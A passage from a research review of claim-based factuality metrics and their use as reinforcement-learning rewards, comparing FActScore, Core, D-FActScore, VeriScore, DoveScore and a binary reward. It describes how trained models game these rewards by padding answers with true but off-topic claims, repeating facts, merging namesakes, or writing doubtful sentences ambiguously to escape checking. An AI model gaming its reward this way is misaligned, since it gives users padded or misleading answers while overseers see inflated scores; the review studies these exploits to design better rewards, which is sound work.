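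| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

With Core, normal text scores highest in every row. The score for GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%, and corrupted biographies no longer outscored clean ones, no matter how many easy sentences followed. Core also lowered the scores of normal text, usually by only a few points but by twelve for the medical answers.

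Removing duplicates cannot by itself explain a score as low as 21.9%, because if a text states one true fact twenty times and Core keeps one version, precision is still 100%. Part of the drop may come from the length penalty that Jiang and colleagues mention in FActScore, which lowers the score of answers with few claims. Core also keeps the most specific version of a fact, which is the most likely to be wrong. If the length penalty matters here, a reward that used Core with plain precision would need another safeguard against very short answers.

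### Where Core can fail

The weights only decide which of several overlapping claims Core keeps. Every claim it selects counts equally, and a dull claim that overlaps with no other is still selected. The list of universal statements excludes "she breathed", but it does not entail that a painter owned brushes or worked with colours, so a policy could pad its output with platitudes about painters. Users can add a relevance judgment to the weight, though experience with SAFE suggests that this removes digressions more reliably than it removes trivia.

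Core also depends on its entailment models. Jiang and colleagues compared three of them and found that the resulting scores for individual texts correlated at 0.98 or above. But they tested them on normal Mistral output, and a policy under pressure to find paraphrases the models don't recognize would write less normal text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives more reason to doubt these models. It used the off-the-shelf version of the model that Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned to produce Core's weights, and checked whether claims followed from the chatbot sentences they came from. The model's answers conflicted with Metropolitansky and Larson's own judgments on 32 of 80 claims in one setup and 12 of 80 in another, while a prompted GPT-4o's answers conflicted with them on five.

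*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), which shares two authors with Core, tested Core on biographies from twelve language models. The average number of claims per biography fell from 43.5 to 24.0, while the average FActScore fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Nearly half of the splitter's claims from ordinary text were apparently redundant, but these were true about as often as the rest. In one version of the paper's pipeline, however, several equivalent claims that Dr. Dre was a rapper survived the filter. Occasional misses like this barely affect an average over thousands of biographies, but a policy could repeat whatever wording gets through.

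Jiang and colleagues tested Core as a metric but did not train a policy with it as the reward. Their tuned models imitated texts written to beat FActScore without Core. The results therefore show that Core blocks two known exploits, but not how well it would work against a model rewarded for finding new ones.

### True claims about two people

Deduplication and weighting assume that a set of true claims makes a true text. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that this can fail when two people share a name. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it search results about two men of that name, a swimmer and an American football coach. The model merged them into one man with the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the coach's year of death, 1970. FActScore checks each claim separately and finds support for it on one man's page or the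 other's, so it gives the biography 100%.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages and asked several models to write a biography from them. The open models often merged people with the same name into one. One answer about the explorer John Hemming said he went to a grammar school that another Hemming had attended and gave him a third Hemming's physics degree from Oxford. This answer also had a FActScore of 100%.

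Their fix, D-FActScore, adds two steps before verification. It first groups the claims by the person they would appear to describe to a reader who knows only the paragraph. It then finds the one Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks all the group's claims against that page. In the Hanley biography, every claim falls into one group because the text reads as if it were about one man. Whichever page the pipeline chooses, the other man's facts fail. The Hemming biography's score drops to 71%. If a paragraph clearly separates two people, its claims form two groups and its score doesn't drop.

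Three annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. ChatGPT fell from 98.3% under FActScore to 92.1% under D-FActScore, Llama from 94.8% to 78.4%, and Tulu, another open model, from 91.9% to 83.2%. Llama therefore ranked above Tulu under FActScore but below it under D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which raises FActScore, while Tulu copied less and more often distinguished between the people. On average, Llama's texts appeared to describe 1.0 person but used facts about 1.7, while ChatGPT's appeared to describe 2.2 people and used facts about 2.3.

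An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but missed much of the problem. It gave Llama 86.4%, about nine points below its automatic FActScore, whereas the annotators had found a gap of sixteen. The automatic version is good enough for ranking models, but as a reward it would still give credit for a good deal of mixing facts about different people. A policy with search results about several namesakes can easily produce such biographies, since copying a true sentence about the wrong person is much easier than finding another fact about the right one. The names were chosen for their ambiguity, so the gap should be smaller for people in general.

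### How the splitter changes the score

In the examples so far, the problems mostly arose after the splitter had produced its claims, but the splitter itself can also account for a large part of the score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same biographies of 500 people, written by twelve models, and left the rest of FActScore unchanged. The table shows averages for four of the methods.

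| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the source sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with finely split examples (R-ND) | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt, based on a grammatical parse | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |

The third column is DecompScore, the measure of splitting quality that Wanner and colleagues propose. The verifier checks each claim against the original sentence instead of Wikipedia, and the score is the number of claims the sentence supports. Their own method, R-ND, has the highest count. Its examples are based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of simple ones, each giving a property of one thing or a relation between two. A sentence about a "French mathematician" then yields one claim about nationality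 and one about profession.

Most of the eleven-point spread in FActScore comes from PredPatt, which was a bad splitter. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and it extracted from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash the claim that the bachelor possessed a master's degree. ChatGPT scored higher than GPT-4 only when PredPatt did the splitting. The splitters that prompted a language model were within about two points of each other, although one produced more than twice as many claims as another. The choice among reasonable splitters may therefore not matter much for comparing finished models.

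Training uses one splitter throughout, so the concern is whether it turns some sentences into more claims than others. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's prompt often produces chains in which each claim repeats the last one and adds a detail, like the four about Michael Collins. Suppose an answer consists of one detailed true sentence, which yields a chain of four claims, and one short false sentence, which yields one. Precision is then 0.80, even though half the sentences are false. A policy could therefore raise its score by putting safe facts in detailed sentences and doubtful ones in short sentences, without adding any facts. Finer splitting does not stop ordinary padding from scoring well either. When Jiang and colleagues used R-ND's splitter, uninformative Mistral text scored 75.9% and repetitive text 78.1%, compared with 53.9% for normal text.

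DecompScore would not detect this, because it measures quality by the number of supported claims and gives full credit for a chain of near-duplicates. It does identify claims that the splitter made up. Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping those before verification, since otherwise the splitter's errors lower the score of the model that wrote the text. Dropping them raised the average FActScore with the original prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%, but could not restore meaning that the splitter had lost.

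### Restoring lost context

A claim often loses its meaning when a splitter removes it from its paragraph. In the DnDScore study, Wanner and colleagues use a biography of Quentin Tarantino that falsely places him in the 1930s and ends by calling him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. A splitter may extract the claim "he was a director" from that last sentence.

The usual remedy is a rewriting step like SAFE's, called decontextualization. This step may turn the true claim "He was a director" into the false claim "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so that one error in the original sentence spreads to every claim drawn from it. Adding context before the splitting has the opposite effect and raises the score. Each rewritten sentence begins by identifying Tarantino as an American filmmaker, and the splitter extracts that fact every time, even though the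 answer never repeated it.

DnDScore gives the verifier the bare claim, the expanded claim as context, and the reference document. The expanded claim shows who "he" refers to, but the verifier checks only whether the bare claim is true, not the added details. For example, a biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera yielded the claim that he began his wrestling career. The rewriting step inserted another wrestler's legal name, and FActScore rejected the expanded claim, while DnDScore accepted the bare one.

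The score depends heavily on the method. The same biographies average 33.0% when FActScore checks bare claims, 46.0% when a model adds context after splitting, and 61.5% when the model adds context before splitting and DnDScore checks the claims. The duplicates that Core can find explain only a little of the last figure, because filtering with Core lowers it to 59.2%.

These averages cannot show which score is closest to the truth. Almost all the judgments that changed with context went from rejection to acceptance. On the same claims, DnDScore accepted 16.5% that FActScore had rejected and rejected only 0.5% that FActScore had accepted. Many of these changes must be corrections, since a verifier can't properly check "she has appeared in several television series" unless the context identifies "she" as Susan Sarandon. But extra context may also make a verifier more lenient. In one of the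 study's examples, the expanded claim calls Prince Daniel of Sweden a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. FActScore accepted this claim, although Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, handles missing context more cautiously. It uses a language model to process an answer sentence by sentence in three stages. The model first removes anything that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguity and decides whether the question and surrounding text resolve it, which they do if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. If the ambiguity remains, Claimify drops the whole sentence. In "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", for example, it is unclear whether both companies did both things. In the third stage, the model splits each remaining sentence into claims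 and puts inferred context in square brackets.

Metropolitansky and Larson also devised a test of whether a claim has enough context. They add as much context as possible, search for evidence again and check whether the verdict changes. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete but lacks context if he said it on a podcast about electric vehicles. A search may find that he opposes regulation of something else, and the claim then fails although the original sentence was accurate.

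They compared Claimify with the splitters of DnDScore, SAFE and VeriScore on 396 chatbot answers. By their test, about 80.5% of Claimify's claims had adequate context, against 78% to 79% for the others. Removing the disambiguation stage did not significantly change this figure. Claimify's lead was much larger on coverage, which they measured by breaking sentences into pieces of information and checking which ones the claims contained. Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable pieces and VeriScore 56.1%. VeriScore's filter therefore missed over two fifths of what it should have checked, which leaves a lot of room for a policy's doubtful statements to go unchecked.

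Claimify does not count a sentence that it cannot disambiguate, even if other parts of the sentence are clear and checkable. Such sentences are rare in ordinary answers, at 2.4% to 5.4% depending on the language model Claimify uses. If Claimify were used in a reward, a policy could make them more common by writing its riskiest sentences so that readers would disagree about what they mean.

### True events in a false order

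Context can settle what a claim refers to, but it does not restore the relation between two claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. A splitter extracts two true facts and discards "because", the only false part. D-FActScore does not address this problem, which Chiang and Lee left to later work.

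One could detect the loss by checking whether the claims together still entail the original sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes such a measure, called completeness, which uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that they do. The Tokyo sentence should score low, because its two facts do not imply that one caused the other. A low score would flag the sentence for a different kind of check, but it would not show whether the causal relation was true.

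Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a large test based on this weakness. GPT-4o-mini broke each of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into a list of events, a program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a fluent new story in the shuffled order. In their example, a woman named Amy leaves her violent partner Mike and later goes out with John. The reordered version contains the same events but puts the outing before the violence, so the outing seems to have provoked Mike. Human annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

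They measured each checker by how often it scored a true summary above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore managed 50.45%. The same language model did better when it read the whole story at once, with 64.23%, so splitting had removed information that the model could partly use. Their own repair, DoveScore, separates claims about events from claims about lasting properties, checks both kinds, and compares the order of the events in the story and the source. If E is the supported share of event claims, D the supported share of descriptive claims, O the share of event pairs in the right order and α the proportion of claims about events, then

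DoveScore = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D.

If a story makes eight true event claims and two true descriptive claims but reverses the order of a third of its event pairs, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.73. FActScore would give it 1.00.

In the test, DoveScore reached 65.25%, only one point more than reading the whole text. When the shuffling was slight, with about a tenth of the event pairs reversed, DoveScore reached 57.87% and a larger model reading the whole text reached 59.24%. A policy could shift the blame by changing the order only slightly, so neither method offers much protection. DoveScore also checks only one relation between events, and a story can imply false causes without reordering them.

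Checking a text as a whole can miss errors in its less prominent parts. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested claims in which the evidence supports the most prominent part and contradicts another. Models of different families and sizes did worse on these than on claims with a single point to check, apparently because they verified the prominent part and stopped. Splitting claims is meant to prevent this mistake. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to combine the advantages of splitting and whole-text checking by collecting evidence for the parts of a claim, such as who, where and when, and then scoring that evidence against the full claim.

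Some misleading answers would pass even a perfect check of every claim and every relation. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who truthfully says they have never lost a game of chess, but has never played one. Listeners infer something false from the true statement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats such inferences as a limit on what logical verification can catch. It also found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

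## Online reinforcement learning and true but off-topic claims, 2025

Jiang and colleagues used examples to teach their models to pad. Whether a model learns to pad from a reward alone depends partly on how often the reward scores its answers. Until 2025, researchers who trained models on claim scores for long answers usually scored each answer once, before training began.

### Ranking stored answers

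Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, collected ten model-written biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored them with FActScore. They paired up the biographies of each person and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Then they trained small Llama models with Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, an algorithm that learns from such pairs. Its loss for one pair is

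−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, π(y) is the probability of answer y under the policy, and π₀(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't include the size of the gap in precision between the two answers, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of forty.

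For Llama-2, supported claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 per biography and errors fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Human evaluators compared Llama-1's biographies with Wikipedia and found that accuracy had risen from 58% to 85%, so the improvement also appeared outside FActScore. But they counted only facts and errors and did not judge whether the facts were worth including. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check relevance in medical answers but skipped this step for biographies, where essentially every fact concerned the right person. Sentences also became simpler, and some biographies no longer followed a natural chronological order.

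*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested how this kind of training affects helpfulness. It compared two copies of a large Llama-2 model, one trained on pairs of answers ranked by factuality and the other on pairs ranked by how well they followed instructions. A GPT-4 judge preferred the factuality-trained copy in 40.8% of comparisons. The model they both started from won only 27.1% against the instruction-trained copy, so factuality training had improved the answers, but by less than instruction-following training had. However, instruction-following training raised errors per biography from 26.8 to 35.0.

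Using both kinds of pairs brought the win rate to 51.7%, with 30.3 errors per biography. Lin and colleagues also discarded any factuality pair whose answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale for instruction following. This presumably kept DPO from training the model to prefer accurate answers that followed instructions poorly.

Chen and colleagues released *Learning to Reason for Factuality* in 2025 and published it at ICML in 2026. Two popular reasoning models had scored 10 and 13 points lower in precision than their non-reasoning counterparts, and Chen and colleagues wanted a model that could reason before answering without that loss. As a baseline, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct offline with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each of about 4,000 synthetic questions, they sampled ten answers, scored them with VeriScore and kept the pair with the largest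 difference in precision. The difference had to exceed 0.1, and the lengths could differ by at most about 10%. More precise answers tend to be shorter, so without the length limit the model learned to write much shorter answers.

The offline model's precision was 67.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original model, and its supported claims rose from 23.5 to 25.7 per answer. The length rule had kept the answers from shrinking, but it did not keep them useful, and the model's win rate was 37.8%.

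### Scoring fresh answers

Stored answers go out of date as the policy changes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this matters by varying how often the policy wrote new answers, from never (offline) to after every update (fully online). For everyday user requests, offline DPO had a win rate of 53.2% on a standard test, compared with 83.1% for online DPO, 81.6% for DPO with new answers every ten updates, and 75.2% for online GRPO. Fresh answers therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The gap between offline and online training was smaller in mathematics, where offline DPO solved 53.7% of one set of problems and the two online methods solved about 58%.

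These experiments did not involve factuality, but a pilot study in *FLAME* gives a related reason to train on the policy's own answers. Lin and colleagues trained a small Llama-2 to prefer biographies written by a copy with search access to those it wrote itself. Its FActScore fell from 39.1% to 23.5%, even though the preferred biographies were more accurate. The model probably learned to write the kind of detail it could not know without searching. Training it instead to prefer the better of its own answers raised the score to 41.6%.

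Scoring fresh answers also lets padding build up from round to round, as in the example of the four biographies, because the reward scores the more heavily padded answers that the policy writes as it trains. Offline training can reinforce padding in the stored answers, but it never scores the answers written later. An online reward that penalises filler can also correct the habit as soon as it appears, even if it developed after the point at which an offline method would have stopped collecting answers.

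The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for scoring answers during training. Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences of an answer to the splitter at once, verified all the claims in parallel and ran the web searches without waiting for each to finish. This cut the average time to under five seconds. With four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, a run scores about 16,000 answers. Scoring them one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and less than a day at the new one.

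### What the policy learned to write

The answer about Leon Wildes that moved on to immigration law comes from early experiments with this setup. The model indicated that it knew little about Wildes, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain the law instead. The answer still received a high score for precision and detail.

The padding rule predicts this, because a general fact about immigration law is much more likely to pass than another fact about Wildes. Chen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article. They describe a single answer with off-topic claims and do not report how common such answers were. But *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, also reports that a VeriScore reward produced correct but irrelevant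 statements, and that a rival reward worked better.

Before starting reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on about 3,000 answers with written-out reasoning. They obtained these answers by showing the model two worked examples. In one, the writer cannot remember whether two or six demonstrators died before the Haymarket Riot and decides to "just mention multiple casualties". In the other, the writer leaves out the names of the teenagers who discovered a cave. These habits are sensible for someone who cannot look anything up, but they taught the policy to be vague before the reward had any influence. The fine-tuning raised precision to 55.9% and lowered the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

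### A reward with three terms

The reward that Chen and colleagues designed against these problems is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, as before. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not separate its reasoning from its conclusion in the required format receives a reward of −1. VeriScore checks only the conclusion, so false statements in the reasoning are not penalized.

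The first term is precision with one added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. This also prevents the policy from getting a full score by stating a single safe fact, since one true claim alone scores 0.50, while twenty true claims score 0.95. Amatya and colleagues observe that the term still rises with length at a fixed precision. At a precision of 0.60, an answer with ten claims scores 0.55 and one with a hundred scores 0.59.

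The second term rewards detail, but it is logarithmic, so each additional claim adds less than the one before. With λ = 0.01, going from six supported claims to sixteen adds only about 0.009.

The third term, which Chen and colleagues call the relevance term, is meant to keep answers on topic. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then chooses the better of that answer and the one being scored. Chen and colleagues prompt it to ignore length, not to favour its own answer and not to check facts. They used the original model so they did not have to run another one, and they did not try a stronger judge. Because the judge assesses general quality, an irrelevant answer loses reward only if this fairly small model rates it lower.

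### Higher precision, lower win rate

To see what each term does, Chen and colleagues trained models with different weights on the terms and tested them on six sets of questions. The table shows the averages. GPT-4o judged the win rate in these tests.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, untrained | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
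| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarded for precision alone, the policy made fewer than half as many unsupported claims and about a quarter more supported ones, yet its win rate fell to 43.5%. If the model had only replaced errors with facts, the win rate should have risen, or at worst stayed near 50%, so the answers must have become worse in some way that the claim counts do not capture.

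Padding is one possible explanation. Another is that GPT-4o may fail to detect that an impressive detail is false, and so rate a model as less informative when it stops inventing details. This could account for some of the loss, since the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40.

It does not explain what happened when the reward also included a term for detail. The total rose to about 49 claims, more than in the original model's answers, while the number of unsupported claims hardly changed. Answers contained eight more supported claims than with precision alone, yet they did even worse with the judge. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This also explains why precision rose by nearly five points even though the added term rewarded only quantity. General statements are the most likely to pass verification,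 so they raise both precision and the number of claims.

The size of the change is still odd, because at λ = 0.01 the extra eight supported claims raised the detail term by only about 0.002. That small incentive may have led the policy to pad, or the two runs may have diverged partly by chance. The table has one result per setting and no margins of error.

Comparing the precision-only model with the one that also had the relevance term gives the clearest evidence that claim counts don't fully measure answer quality. The two models differ by about one supported claim and less than one unsupported claim per answer, but their win rates are 43.5% and 54.4%, respectively. Some of that gap may come from the model learning to please judges in general, since the reward and the test both compare its answer with the original model's. But the test used GPT-4o, a different and much stronger judge than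 the one used in training, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues chose the model trained on precision and relevance as their main result. One of its answers, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, shows that an answer can become more accurate and still contain padding. The original model had invented a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left such details out and added the correct address. But it padded the answer by giving both the address and the founding date twice, and by saying that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs and to advances in medicine.

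The results on the hardest questions, a set called Factory-Hard, are also open to doubt. The main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and its precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, while its win rate was 47.1%. Supported claims grew most, in relative terms, on the questions where the original model's precision was lowest, which is where the padding rule predicts the largest gain from filler. Reasoning could also explain the growth, since it can help a model recall facts it would otherwise omit, and nobody counted the filler claims in these answers.

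### When the judge can deter padding

The reward formula shows how much padding the relevance term can prevent. Take λ = 0, as in the main model, and add k true, off-topic claims to an answer. If the verifier accepts them all, the first term rises by

k(T − S + 1)/((T + 1)(T + k + 1)).

Let d be the resulting fall in the probability that the judge prefers the answer. The expected penalty for the padding is μd, so the padding lowers the expected reward only if μd is larger than the gain. Since d cannot exceed 1, the expected penalty is at most μ, which is 0.1.

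Six of the ten claims in the painter's biography are supported. Adding ten true but off-topic claims raises the first term of the reward from 6/11 to 16/21, a gain of about 0.22. This is more than twice the most the judge's verdict can lower the reward, so padding raises the total reward even if it turns a certain win into a certain loss. Four off-topic claims are enough for a net gain.

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 gains much less from ten off-topic claims: its first term rises by about 0.05, from 18/21 to 28/31. Padding then lowers the expected reward if it reduces the chance of winning by more than 46 percentage points. But the gain keeps growing with k, and fifty off-topic claims would again outweigh even a certain loss. Enough padding can do this unless S/(T + 1) is at least 0.9.

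The relevance term is therefore weakest on questions the model knows little about, where padding raises the reward most. The original model's answers averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims, and adding twelve true but off-topic claims to such an answer would outweigh the judge. The term probably helped so much in the experiment because a policy learns to pad gradually. GRPO compares four answers to the same question, which may differ by only a little filler. In an answer of that average size, the first filler claim adds only about 0.01 to the reward, so the judge can cancel the gain if that claim lowers the chance of winning by about ten points. A conspicuous digression might lower it that much, but one stray fact probably would not.

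The deterrent also disappears when an answer would lose the relevance comparison anyway. Suppose the policy's answer admits to knowing little about Leon Wildes, while the original model's answer makes up a full career for him. The judge has instructions not to check facts and may well prefer the made-up career. The honest answer then has no relevance reward left to lose, so adding correct facts about immigration law only raises its total reward.

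A larger detail weight weakens the deterrent further. With λ = 0.1, adding ten off-topic claims to the answer with 18 of 20 claims supported raises its detail term by about 0.04, which brings the total gain to nearly 0.09. Padding then raises the expected reward unless it makes the judge almost certain to reject an answer it would otherwise have preferred. This fits the last row of the table, where supported claims reached 44.2 and the win rate dropped below 50% again.

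Raising μ would give the judge more influence. At μ = 0.25, the judge's score could outweigh the ten off-topic claims in the painter's biography. However, the judge does not assess accuracy, and *FLAME* had already found that training for helpfulness alone increases errors. Chen and colleagues report results only for μ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

Comparing answers with the original model's does not always prevent short answers either. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter online reward, which gave credit only if every claim in an answer passed. Their policies learned to write brief, uninformative answers. In one configuration, a small Qwen model dropped from 16.6 claims per biography to 5.2. They then added a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the number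 of claims hardly rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones, even though it was meant to ignore accuracy. Directly rewarding the number of claims restored length but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

### One checker and no human readers

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked their results because of the cost, which they estimate at four dollars per answer. Checking a hundred answers from each of two models would have cost about $800, much less than a full evaluation. Human readers could have marked which supported claims addressed the question. This would have measured padding directly, whereas the win rate is only indirect evidence of it.

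They also warn that a policy trained against VeriScore may adapt to its peculiarities, so they used different language models in training and testing. In training, Llama-3.3-70B split the answers into claims and verified them, while the tests used the original VeriScore with its own fine-tuned splitter and verifier. This helps if the policy has learned to exploit one model's mistakes, but not with weaknesses in the method itself, because both versions rely on Google Search, skip opinions and give full credit for true claims that are off-topic. No one has yet independently confirmed the published gains, and a much shorter rerun by Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce them.

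## One verdict for the whole answer, late 2025

In October 2025, another group tried to stop padding by getting rid of the claim count. In the reward that Tong Chen and colleagues proposed in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a verifier reads the whole answer beside some retrieved passages. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. (The three-term reward with the relevance judge comes from a different group, led by Xilun Chen.)

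The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, Tong Chen and colleagues searched Google with the text of a reference answer and saved up to ten web pages before training began. They discarded questions with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight passages that best matched the question and the new answer, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, checked the answer against them. Checking the whole answer at once, instead of each claim separately, made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

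The verifier reads the whole answer, so it can also check how the statements relate. Its instructions count wrong causes and wrongly ordered events as errors, so it could in principle catch the false "because" in the sentence about Tokyo and Mount Fuji, which splitting would remove. Under the same instructions, neither an omission nor a statement that the passages don't mention is an error.

### Why padding stops paying

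Suppose an answer contains n claims, and claim i passes with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. The expected reward is the chance that they all pass:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Adding a claim multiplies the answer's chance of passing by a number no greater than 1. Even safe filler therefore cannot raise the expected reward, whereas under a precision reward it does so whenever q > S/T. Ten platitudes, each with a 99% chance of passing, would lower the answer's chance by about a tenth. Repeating a fact makes no difference, because the copy passes whenever the original does.

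The chance that every claim passes falls quickly as an answer makes more claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, ten claims will all pass about 60% of the time, and twenty only about 36%.

Each of the six versions of the painter's biography contains at least two false claims, so a verifier that caught every falsehood would give all six a score of zero. The strength of a single verdict is that adding ten obvious facts or ten repetitions would earn nothing. Its weakness is that correcting two of the four errors would also earn nothing, because two remain.

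A single pass-or-fail verdict can leave a policy with little to learn from. If all of GRPO's answers to a question fail, every advantage is zero. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a fact-checking model, describes the same problem for any pass-or-fail reward on a task whose parts must all be right. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under the pass-or-fail rule, and answers with rubric scores around 0.9 got zero.

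Tong Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. If each answer has a 36% chance of passing, about 97% of these groups of eight contain both passes and failures. If the chance is 1%, only about 8% do. Their reward probably avoids such low pass rates because it fails an answer only for a contradiction, which is much easier to avoid than a claim with no supporting source.

### Fewer false claims, about as many correct ones

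Tong Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with this reward and several others. They measured hallucination in long answers as the share of claims that retrieved evidence did not support, and in short answers as the share of questions the model answered wrongly. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and adjusts for length.

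| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on answers ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

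On long answers, the binary reward beat VeriScore by only about three points, and nearly all of that came from biographies. On questions about a wider range of people, places and things, the two were almost level, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, one of the ten ability tests, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the binary model lost less than one.

In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward cut long-form hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore cut it to 46.9%, a much wider gap between the two rewards than in the larger model. But VeriScore hurt answer quality less than it did in the larger model, with the AlpacaEval score falling from 41.7 to 38.4.

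The binary reward cut the larger model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. Under Xilun Chen's rewards, by contrast, the number of supported claims rose. The model trained with the binary reward seems to have deleted mostly unsupported claims, though the counts don't show that the 8.6 correct claims are the same kind of facts as the original 8.8. The model could have dropped some difficult facts and added easier ones. The AlpacaEval result is some evidence against this, since answers there also became shorter without losing more often.

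On short-answer questions, the policy learned to decline when it lacked an answer. It declined 55.2% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, the model was right as often as before training, so training hadn't removed the knowledge.

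### What stops the answers from shrinking

Under the product rule, removing any claim with less than a 100% chance of passing raises the expected reward, and an answer that says only "I don't know" always passes. The protection against this comes from the penalty for straying from the original model, which training subtracts from the reward, and not from the reward itself.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this combination should produce in theory. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of writing answer y, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

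π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

A binary reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. If the original model was three times as likely to write one passing answer as another, the new policy is too. As β gets smaller, the policy approaches the original model with its failing answers filtered out. Tong Chen and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument in the ICML 2026 version of their paper, that the reward preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

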